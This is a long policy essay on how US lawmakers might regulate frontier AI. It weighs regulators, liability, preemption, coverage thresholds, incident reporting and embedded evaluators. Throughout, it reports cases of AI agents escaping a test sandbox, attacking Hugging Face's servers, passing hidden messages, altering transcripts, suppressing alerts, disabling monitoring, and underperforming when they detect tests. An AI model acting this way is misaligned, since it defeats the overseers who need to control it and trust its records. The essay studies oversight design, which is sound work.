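Unless Congress passes the federal bills before 3 January 2027, they will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The next Congress may be more receptive. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives the Democrats at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats after November's elections. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican votes in the Senate and up to 40 in the House, even if every Democrat voted to override. Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting and kill switches might attract majorities of that size. A cabinet department with the power to ban a whole class of AI seems much less likely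 to attract them.

### The case for a dedicated body

Supporters of a dedicated body argue mainly that it would build up expertise, give one institution clear responsibility, and be able to act before harm occurs.

Officials need people who understand AI systems to judge whether a sandbox is secure or a model's logs are reliable. Korinek pointed out that most AI researchers, and the most powerful computers and models, were in private companies. He thought a body devoted to controlling AI could attract some leading experts because many of them recognise how much is at stake. An existing department could hire them too, but might find it harder if AI were one of its many responsibilities.

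The argument from responsibility is stronger. Before the July attack, no public official had the job of checking whether OpenAI's tests could harm outsiders. After it, California's Attorney General investigated OpenAI, the European Commission sent questions and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing.

In support of acting early, Korinek observed that in all of his examples, companies discovered the loss of control only after it had happened. Late discovery was tolerable for an offensive chatbot, but it becomes riskier as people delegate more decisions to more capable systems.

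Korinek also argued from history that the United States regularly creates new bodies for dangerous technologies, and wrote that it established the NRC "at the onset of the nuclear age". But the NRC opened in 1975, almost two decades after the first American commercial reactor. Until then the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress separated the two jobs because critics thought they conflicted. This history supports a new body for a better reason than Korinek's, which is that the Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, so a Commerce Secretary with the power to suspend models would face a similar conflict.

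A new body does not have to come first. An existing department already has staff, lawyers and offices, so it can probably begin sooner. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 90 days to write its first rules, a deadline that a new commission could hardly meet. Congress could give a department emergency powers now and move them to a dedicated regulator later, much as it did with nuclear safety.

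### Overlap, delay and false assurance

A general AI regulator would overlap with the agencies that already regulate cars, medicines and banks. Korinek proposed that the existing agency lead wherever it has authority, with his council advising. If a self-driving car crashed, for example, the highway safety agency would handle it. The council would lead only when an AI system had effects that no agency covered or that involved several agencies' fields.

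That rule would work reasonably well for finished products. Under it, overlap also seems a weaker objection to a body that supervises developers' own training and testing, since no sector regulator is responsible for those. It would be harder to apply when a hospital or bank used an agent built on a faulty model. Responsibility would then be split, as it is between AESIA and the AI Office in Europe, and the two regulators would need to agree in advance on which could order the agent switched off.

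Another objection is that regulation would slow American companies down while Chinese ones continued. At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Korinek replies that clear rules can help innovation by telling companies what to expect and by preventing them from cutting corners to outdo each other. That is plausible for inexpensive common safety standards, but less so for a long pause or slow licensing, which would cause real delays. Some rules could also strengthen the American position. Wiblin, for example, suggests requiring companies to protect their model weights from Chinese theft before they train more powerful models.

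Official approval could also make people too confident. If a regulator approved a model that had behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested, customers might check it less carefully, and the developer could cite the approval in court as evidence that it had taken care. Several proposals also rely on auditors, but Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

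This is a good reason for a regulator to approve models only for stated uses and to publish what its tests could not establish. It is a weaker reason to have no regulator, because companies can already cite voluntary government tests and auditors they hired.

### The nuclear precedent

Sunstein and Korinek both treat the NRC as a model, but opponents of AI licensing often treat it as a warning, arguing that companies stopped building reactors after the United States gave a commission power over them.

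The dates support only part of this claim. American orders for new reactors peaked in 1973 and had collapsed by 1975, the year the NRC opened. Electricity demand had grown more slowly since the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made decade-long projects expensive to finance. Utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. The Atomic Energy Commission had already been tightening its rules, so regulation may have contributed to the early decline, but the NRC could not have started it.

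Regulation made reactors more expensive. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to plants already under construction, and utilities had to redo finished work while paying interest on their loans.

The record since 2010 makes it easier to separate licensing from other causes. The NRC licensed more than a dozen new reactors, but companies have finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. In South Carolina, the owners abandoned two licensed reactors in 2017 after their main contractor, Westinghouse, filed for bankruptcy. Companies never started building most of the others, largely because natural gas was cheap.

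This does not fully clear the NRC of blame, since a company that expects a long and costly review may never apply. Congress accepted part of the criticism in 2024, when it told the commission to update its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. But the evidence falls well short of showing that regulation alone stopped new reactors.

The comparison may still understate the risk of delay for AI. A reactor takes many years to build and then runs for decades, so an extra year of review is a modest part of its life. AI developers release new models every few months, and a one-year review could leave a model out of date before anyone used it. An AI regulator would therefore have to work much faster than the NRC to slow its industry no more than the NRC slows the nuclear industry.

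### Liability as an alternative

Liability law makes those who cause harm pay for it. Hawley argued for this approach at his subcommittee's hearing on 30 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He said that an AI agent is a product, and that a company that makes one recklessly should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room. He announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

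Recklessness is a demanding test because it usually means that someone knew about a serious risk and disregarded it. A claimant might show this for the July attack, since OpenAI's responders had let the agents continue after the June alert. It would be harder to show for a company whose monitoring was so poor that it never received an alert. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at the hearing to adopt strict liability instead, which would make a developer pay for the harm its system caused even if the developer had been careful. He also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human defendants.

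California has already sued OpenAI under existing law. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

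According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. Bonta also cites a report OpenAI published in October, which said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. These are allegations in a lawsuit, but the last one is based on OpenAI's own account.

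If California wins, the judge could do part of a regulator's job by ordering specific safeguards and supervising them. The order would bind only one company, probably after years of litigation, and the judge would have to rely on expert witnesses hired by the two sides. A regulator could set the same requirement for every developer at once.

Damages alone are even less suited to the worst risks. The prospect of paying encourages a company to take care only if it could pay. Suppose a company with $1 trillion in assets takes a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $10 billion to prevent the accident, even though the risk to everyone else justifies spending up to $100 billion. Compulsory insurance narrows the gap only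 if an insurer can cover the loss.

Money also cannot repair every harm. Korinek gave the example of a social network that contributes to deadly riots. The company can change its system afterwards, but this does not undo the deaths. Similarly, if an agent copied itself to computers that nobody could find, a court could order the developer to pay, but not to retrieve the copies. A severe enough catastrophe might leave no court to hear the claim.

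Private claims also deal poorly with near misses, because compensation depends on the harm that actually happened. The July attack did much less harm than it could have. Hugging Face might recover the cost of cleaning up its servers, but that amount would reflect little of the danger of losing track of the agents for several days. A regulator can treat such an incident as a warning and require changes even when nobody has suffered a large loss.

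Liability still has advantages that a regulator lacks. Injured people can sue without waiting for officials to act, and lawyers can force a company to hand over internal documents. Liability also covers ordinary harms that are too small or varied for a national regulator to anticipate. US nuclear law combines the two. It requires reactor operators to hold licences and, since 1957, to arrange financial cover for accidents, with a cap on what they must pay. Hawley also seems to consider liability and regulation compatible, since he sponsors both the planned liability bill and the bill on testing by the Energy Department.

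### Federal floor or federal ceiling

If Congress creates a federal authority, it must also decide how far federal law will preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter. A federal floor would set minimum rules and let states add stricter ones, while a ceiling would prevent states from going further.

In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried a narrower version in June 2026. Their draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers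 would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report accidents to the Commerce Department's testing centre, among other new federal duties. The law firm DLA Piper found in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers.

The case for a federal ceiling on state rules is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If California and New York required different tests, the developer would have to do both, and a state that stopped a training run would stop it for everyone. Trump administration officials have also sought preemption to help innovation. Opposition comes from both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

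Newsom wants Congress either to adopt California's framework or to treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling" (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The case for a floor is that states have already imposed enforceable duties while Congress has not. States can also try different approaches before anyone knows which works best.

A federal ceiling on state AI laws would be easier to defend if Congress also created an authority with the power to inspect and stop dangerous systems. Developers would then have one set of rules, and the public would have a regulator that could act nationwide. If Congress displaced state laws but left the federal centre dependent on companies' consent, the country would lose its main enforceable rules on frontier developers, and California would lose the chance to create a shutdown power.

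Congress would also have to decide how far preemption extends beyond AI-specific laws. California is suing OpenAI under public nuisance and unfair competition laws that apply to all businesses. If Congress blocked only AI statutes, state judges could still order developers to change how they train and test their models.

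## Which systems and companies would be covered

Two models carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, and a research model that no customer had used. An authority that could supervise only products on sale would have had no power over the research model. Most bills instead define coverage by the computing power that went into a model or by money. They could also use what a model can do, or what a company permits an agent to do.

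### Training compute

A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models, that number is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act generally covers models that use at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to presume that a model carries systemic risk. Hawley's bill on testing by the Energy Department sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶, and the Secretary of Energy could change this definition only with Congress's approval, according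 to Congress Docket.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that the law can apply during training, long before release, because developers can estimate their compute use in advance. The threshold also excludes most universities and small companies.

A fixed computing threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, starting with GPT-4 in 2023. It projected that about 10 models would exceed 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. An authority could raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable, but this would exempt models at least as capable as ones the law used to cover, because developers keep learning to get more from the same computing. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every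 eight months. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁵ model in two years with an eighth of the computing.

Some capable models have always been below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Weeks later DeepSeek built a reasoning model on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several maths and coding tests.

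Companies can also get under a threshold deliberately. They can train a small model on a large one's answers and count only the small model's training, or let a model do more of its computing when it answers questions. Lawmakers can prevent some of this by counting the computing used at every stage, and California's SB 53 already counts later fine-tuning. A bill from the previous Congress based its threshold on hardware instead, covering data centres with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40% efficiency, such a centre could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about three days. Large data centres are hard to hide, but regulators can tell little from their size about what is running inside.

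### Money spent and earned

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to outside users and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

To compare the two kinds of threshold, suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million hours and about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, while a 10²⁵ training run costs only about $14 million. The superintelligence bill would therefore cover much smaller projects. If rental prices halved, the Kill Switch Act's threshold would double in computing terms without an amendment. SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, covers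 a model that passes either 10²⁶ operations or $100 million. At these prices, a model would pass the cost threshold first.

Revenue is easy to audit, and a revenue test spares companies that could not afford to comply. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence said at its launch in 2024 that it would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, so it could remain exempt from a revenue test until then. A company that includes its AI free in another product could also attribute the income to that product.

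Anthropic's proposed framework addresses the first problem by counting research spending as well as revenue. It would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act similarly bases its audit requirements on a company's resources as well as its revenue, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

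### Capability and the definition of superintelligence

Computing power and revenue are proxies for what a model can do, which is lawmakers' concern. A capability test addresses that concern directly but is much harder to write.

The superintelligence bill shows how hard it is to define which systems a law covers. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September defined superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Current models arguably match people across a broad range of tasks, so this definition could have banned products already on sale. When the sponsors introduced the bill three weeks later, their announcement narrowed the definition to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando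 Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

The newer wording still leaves unclear whether a system must outperform an average adult or the best specialist in each field, and how to count domains. No one could safely test whether a system can overthrow a government, either. These gaps matter more than usual because people could go to prison for breaking the ban, and American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. Hawley's bill uses another definition, which includes long-term autonomous operation.

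Narrower capabilities are easier to test. An authority could check whether a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, or do most of the work of building its successor. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports Casar as saying that the superintelligence bill targets the second capability, known as recursive self-improvement.

But developers could avoid coverage by testing half-heartedly, since a model given poor tools or too little time will look less capable. A model that recognises the test might also underperform. Even accurate testing can't begin until there is a model to test, so a capability test works best alongside a compute threshold that the authority can use to decide which models to examine.

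### What an agent is permitted to do

A model that can only answer questions poses little danger, but the same model poses far more if it has an administrator's password. A permission test would therefore base coverage on whether an agent can use credentials, execute code, reach the internet or spend money. It could cover a hospital that connects a purchased model to its patient records, even if the hospital has never trained one.

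The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September, comes closest to this approach. According to WLRN, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them, monitoring their actions and deciding whether those actions fall under accepted uses.

Programmers routinely let coding agents execute code and reach the internet, so a broad test based on permissions would cover more ordinary users than a national authority could supervise individually. The authority could set general rules for logging and access, and reserve closer supervision for agents that control something like a power grid. It would also have to consider agents together, because a company could give one agent the credentials and another the internet connection, then let them exchange messages.

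### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have reached the Hugging Face incident?

If the act had been in force in July, OpenAI would probably have been a covered company. OpenAI does not publish its models' development costs, but GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model very likely cost more than $100 million. The bill uses "developed" where other laws use "trained", so the cost of failed experiments might count too.

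The revenue test is harder to apply because the bill counts only revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. OpenAI earned billions of dollars in 2025, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not go on sale until 2026, so it had no qualifying revenue if each model counts as a separate technology. OpenAI could still qualify through an older model such as GPT-5, which it had sold since August 2025. A newer company whose first successful model was only a few months old might not be covered.

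The research model had no outside users, but the bill may still cover it. The bill defines "covered technology" by computing cost alone, and it requires a covered company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". The conditions on sales and outside users determine which companies are covered. Once a company is covered, its expensive unreleased models appear to be covered too.

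The last requirement most likely excludes the attack, because a "covered incident" must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability at the time. Without that exclusion, the attack would have had a good chance of qualifying, because the bill counts concealment from a monitoring mechanism and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. The bill repeats the testing exclusion in its definition of loss of control.

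The Secretary of Homeland Security could argue that the emergency power still applies, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not under OpenAI's control or part of any test. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define and which need not be controlled. A court might accept either reading, and an emergency power should not depend on such a dispute.

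Congress would have to fix this by amending the exclusion, for example to cover only events that stay inside the test environment. The bill tells the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days and then every year, so the department could change the cost and revenue thresholds. But the bill gives it no such power over the definition of "covered incident".

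Oddly, the exclusion also means the act might have applied to OpenAI's agents first using the company's software store as a message board, but not to the more serious break-in at another company. The message-board use began in May during training, which is not testing in the ordinary sense. Other 2026 incidents raise the same problem. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes three intrusions by Anthropic's models from outside evaluators' test environments, and one by a Meta model after a mistake in setting up a test.

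The other approaches would have led to different results in July. The 10²⁵ threshold would very probably have covered both models from the start of training, along with dozens of models that had never attacked anyone. Hawley's bill would probably have covered OpenAI too, since it defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system, according to Congress.wiki. The bill's list of adverse incidents includes loss of control, scheming and attempts at either, which describes the attack much better than the Kill Switch Act does.

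A test of hacking ability should have identified both models as dangerous. But the agents escaped while OpenAI was running such a test, so a law based on capability would need to regulate the tests as well as the models that fail them. A test based on the agents' permissions could easily have missed the danger, because they weren't given internet access or outside credentials but obtained both themselves. The authority would have needed to ask what the agents could reach if the sandbox failed.

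### Internal models and open weights

The largest gap in laws based on sales or release is that they miss internal use. Developers usually have their most capable models before anyone else does, and may run them with fewer filters and wider access to company systems than a customer would get. A model can escape at that stage, as happened in July. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to address the risks of internal use in their safety frameworks. A federal law could also cover internal use by applying from the start of training to any company above a compute or research-spending threshold, whether or not it has a product.

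Open-weight models create the opposite problem. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computers can run a copy, and no single operator has them all. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate a system and offer it through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", which may not include a downloadable file. The developer may also earn little from a model it gives away, while dozens of hosting companies each earn less than $500 million from it. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider how companies make weights available when updating the definitions. But Lieu has promoted the bill mainly as a response to hacking by "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

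An authority has most influence over an open-weight model before the developer publishes it. Afterwards, it can still supervise large hosting companies and anyone who substantially modifies the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold excludes people who make small adjustments, even though a small adjustment can remove a model's safeguards.

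### Naming companies instead of fixing a number

Financial regulators faced a similar problem after the 2008 crisis, in which AIG, an insurer rather than a bank, nearly collapsed. In 2010, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council and let it designate non-bank firms for Federal Reserve supervision if their failure could endanger the financial system. The council could consider a firm's debts and links to other firms as well as its size, so a firm could not avoid designation simply by staying below a published threshold.

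The council designated only four firms: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. It designated MetLife in December 2014, about 17 months after starting its in-depth review. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down the designation because the council had ignored the costs to the company and departed from its own guidance on assessing how likely the firm was to get into trouble. The council released GE Capital that year after the firm had sold much of its business, which was arguably a success for the policy. The Trump administration then dropped the MetLife appeal, and the council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, leaving no non-bank firm under this kind of supervision.

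An AI authority could not take 17 months to designate a company, because a developer might release several models in that time. It could make a designation take effect immediately and hear the company's objections afterwards, but the designation would still need published criteria and recorded reasons to survive in court. A compute or spending threshold should also cover the largest developers automatically, so that officials who dislike regulation cannot prevent all coverage by declining to designate anyone. The EU combines the two methods. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations are presumed to be covered, their developers can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if it is comparably capable.

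Fixed thresholds are also vulnerable to political pressure. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act automatically applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that looser rules adopted after the 2018 law had impeded effective supervision of the bank.

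## How an authority would find out what a system is doing

Even when a law covers a developer, the authority has to find out what the developer's systems are doing. It can wait for the company to report trouble, demand records, hear from staff, or station its own people inside the company. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to discover that its agents were responsible, so an authority that relied only on OpenAI's reports would not have known any sooner.

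### Incident reports

A reporting rule must specify what triggers a report, how long the reporter has to file it, and when that period begins. Most of the debate in 2026 has been about the deadline. The shortest deadline in the November report to Governor Newsom is 24 hours, for an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Al Bayan. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models.

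The table applies these and the other deadlines to the July attack, counting either from 27 June, the date of the monitoring alert, or from 20 July, when OpenAI's staff linked the agents to Hugging Face. It does not cover whether each law would have treated these events as reportable.

| Deadline | Where it comes from | Report due if the clock started on 27 June | Report due if the clock started on 20 July |
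|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California proposal, for imminent catastrophic risk | 28 June | 21 July |
| 48 hours | California proposal, for other critical incidents | 29 June | 22 July |
| 72 hours | New York's RAISE Act | 30 June | 23 July |
| 5 days | EU code of practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 July | 25 July |
| 15 days | AI Kill Switch Act; current California law | 12 July | 4 August |

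The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. If the reporting period had started on 20 July, every report would have come too late to help Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced its role publicly on 21 July anyway. If the period had started at the June alert, officials would have known under a 48-hour rule nine days before the agents set up their new message board, but a 15-day rule would have let OpenAI wait until the attack was under way.

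The trigger therefore matters more than the deadline. OpenAI's responders saw no need to act on the June alert, so they would probably not have reported it under a rule that covered only events they considered dangerous. A better trigger would be an event staff can observe without judging its importance, such as an agent obtaining administrator rights that nobody gave it or reaching the internet from a closed environment. This would produce more reports about minor events. But if California's figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI is right, the number of reports from a handful of large developers would be manageable.

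Other industries report much faster. American nuclear plants must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many less serious events. They then usually have 60 days to send a full written report. Banks have 36 hours to tell their regulator about a serious computer incident. An AI authority could copy the two-stage nuclear system, because a company can report a problem long before it can explain it. But the July attack spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours, so a 24-hour notice would help more with preventing later attacks than with stopping one already under way.

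The authority should also take reports from victims, because the business that sees the damage is often not the one that trained the model. An authority that heard from Hugging Face on 13 July could have asked every large developer to check whether its agents had been contacting the company's servers. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act relies heavily on disclosures by providers, even though responsibility for an agent is spread across several companies.

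Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about failures that nobody else has noticed. Aviation reduced this problem by making some reports safe to file. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI authority could offer similar leniency for near misses, but it should not offer it to companies that knew about a serious failure and let it continue.

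### Inspecting records

Inspection lets an authority look for problems that a company has missed or hidden. Useful records include logs, transcripts of what agents did, training data, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). OpenAI has agreed to show outside assessors some of each, along with source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

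Access has to begin well before release. Outside testers traditionally received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. Testing the model alone could not have shown that OpenAI's staff would misjudge the June alert.

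Developers have already let reviewers see a good deal of private material. METR says that when it reviewed a 2025 risk report by Anthropic, the company gave it internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. This works well when the developer cooperates, but a reviewer who sees only what an uncooperative developer hands over cannot know what is missing. An authority would therefore need the right to choose which records it sees and to forbid the developer from deleting them.

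An authority could also easily obtain more records than it can read. OpenAI at first gave the investigators of the July attack only two days on site, then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, later wrote that the AI agents helping them read produced results that were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An authority with permanent access could spread the reading over months and have people check a random sample of the AI agents' conclusions.

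The records may also be false, as the altered transcripts from July show. The best protection is a second record that the agent cannot access, such as a cloud provider's log of network traffic. If the log shows contact with an outside server that the transcript omits, investigators know that something is wrong, even if they don't yet know what happened.

### Staff and whistleblowers

Employees can tell an inspector which records matter. They may know that a monitor was switched off for a week, or that a manager overruled a warning. This only works if inspectors can speak to them without the company listening. METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews.

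OpenAI's terms for outside assessors fall short of that. If an employee contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, added that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there are no standards yet for such work.

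Whistleblower laws protect people who come forward on their own. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers, but it covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the software store might not qualify, even though they might be the first to notice agents using it to leave messages for each other.

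Newsom's November report recommends extending the protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. The case for including contractors is strong because developers often hire outside firms to run tests. Anthropic's models carried out three of their 2026 intrusions from test environments run by outside evaluators, whose staff may have been better placed than Anthropic's to see the problem. Former employees matter because people often speak only after leaving, when a company can still threaten to sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. American securities rules already forbid companies to use such agreements to stop people reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and an AI law could do the same.

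Formal protection for staff who dissent also requires someone to judge disputed cases. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026, a case the Wall Street Journal covered, according to *AI #192*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a dismissal punishes misconduct or dissent, so an authority would need to be able to examine the company's reasons.

Outside researchers face a similar legal risk when they test a model without the developer's permission. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom had requested, recommended legal "safe harbors" for these researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

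### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have signed only the White House Accord's looser promise to work with outside auditors. In November, Amodei called for legislation with five elements, including embedded evaluators (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

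Anthropic has come closer to the original promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though the company says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

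METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks and incidents without the company's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly challenge them without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom to publish. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report but needs permission to publish its findings.

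OpenAI announced its own arrangements a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them or over their successors. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to check whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviours such as deception. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the lab's access is not "employee-like".

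| Evaluator and company | What it can examine | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk assessors can | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture; narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase; narrower than METR's own proposal |
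| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | OpenAI can withhold material and must approve staff contacts |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

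Two of these restrictions would have mattered in July. Transluce could have reported its findings about OpenAI's unreleased research model to the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee, which will receive its full findings, but could not have published them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's true account could therefore stay private because OpenAI declined to confirm it, although Apollo could disclose the refusal.

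Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. That seems fair, though the assessors can still learn things that no outsider could have learned a year earlier. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. An authority could use such lists to decide which kinds of access to make compulsory.

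Most of the evaluators' money comes from sources other than the AI companies. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and desks. METR depends largely on donations and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Outside funding avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it makes safety evaluations at some of the world's most valuable companies dependent on philanthropy.

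### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Nuclear regulation is a closer match. The NRC has placed resident inspectors at American power plants since 1978, normally at least two per site. Its rules require a plant to provide office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Altman voluntarily promised nearly the same thing.

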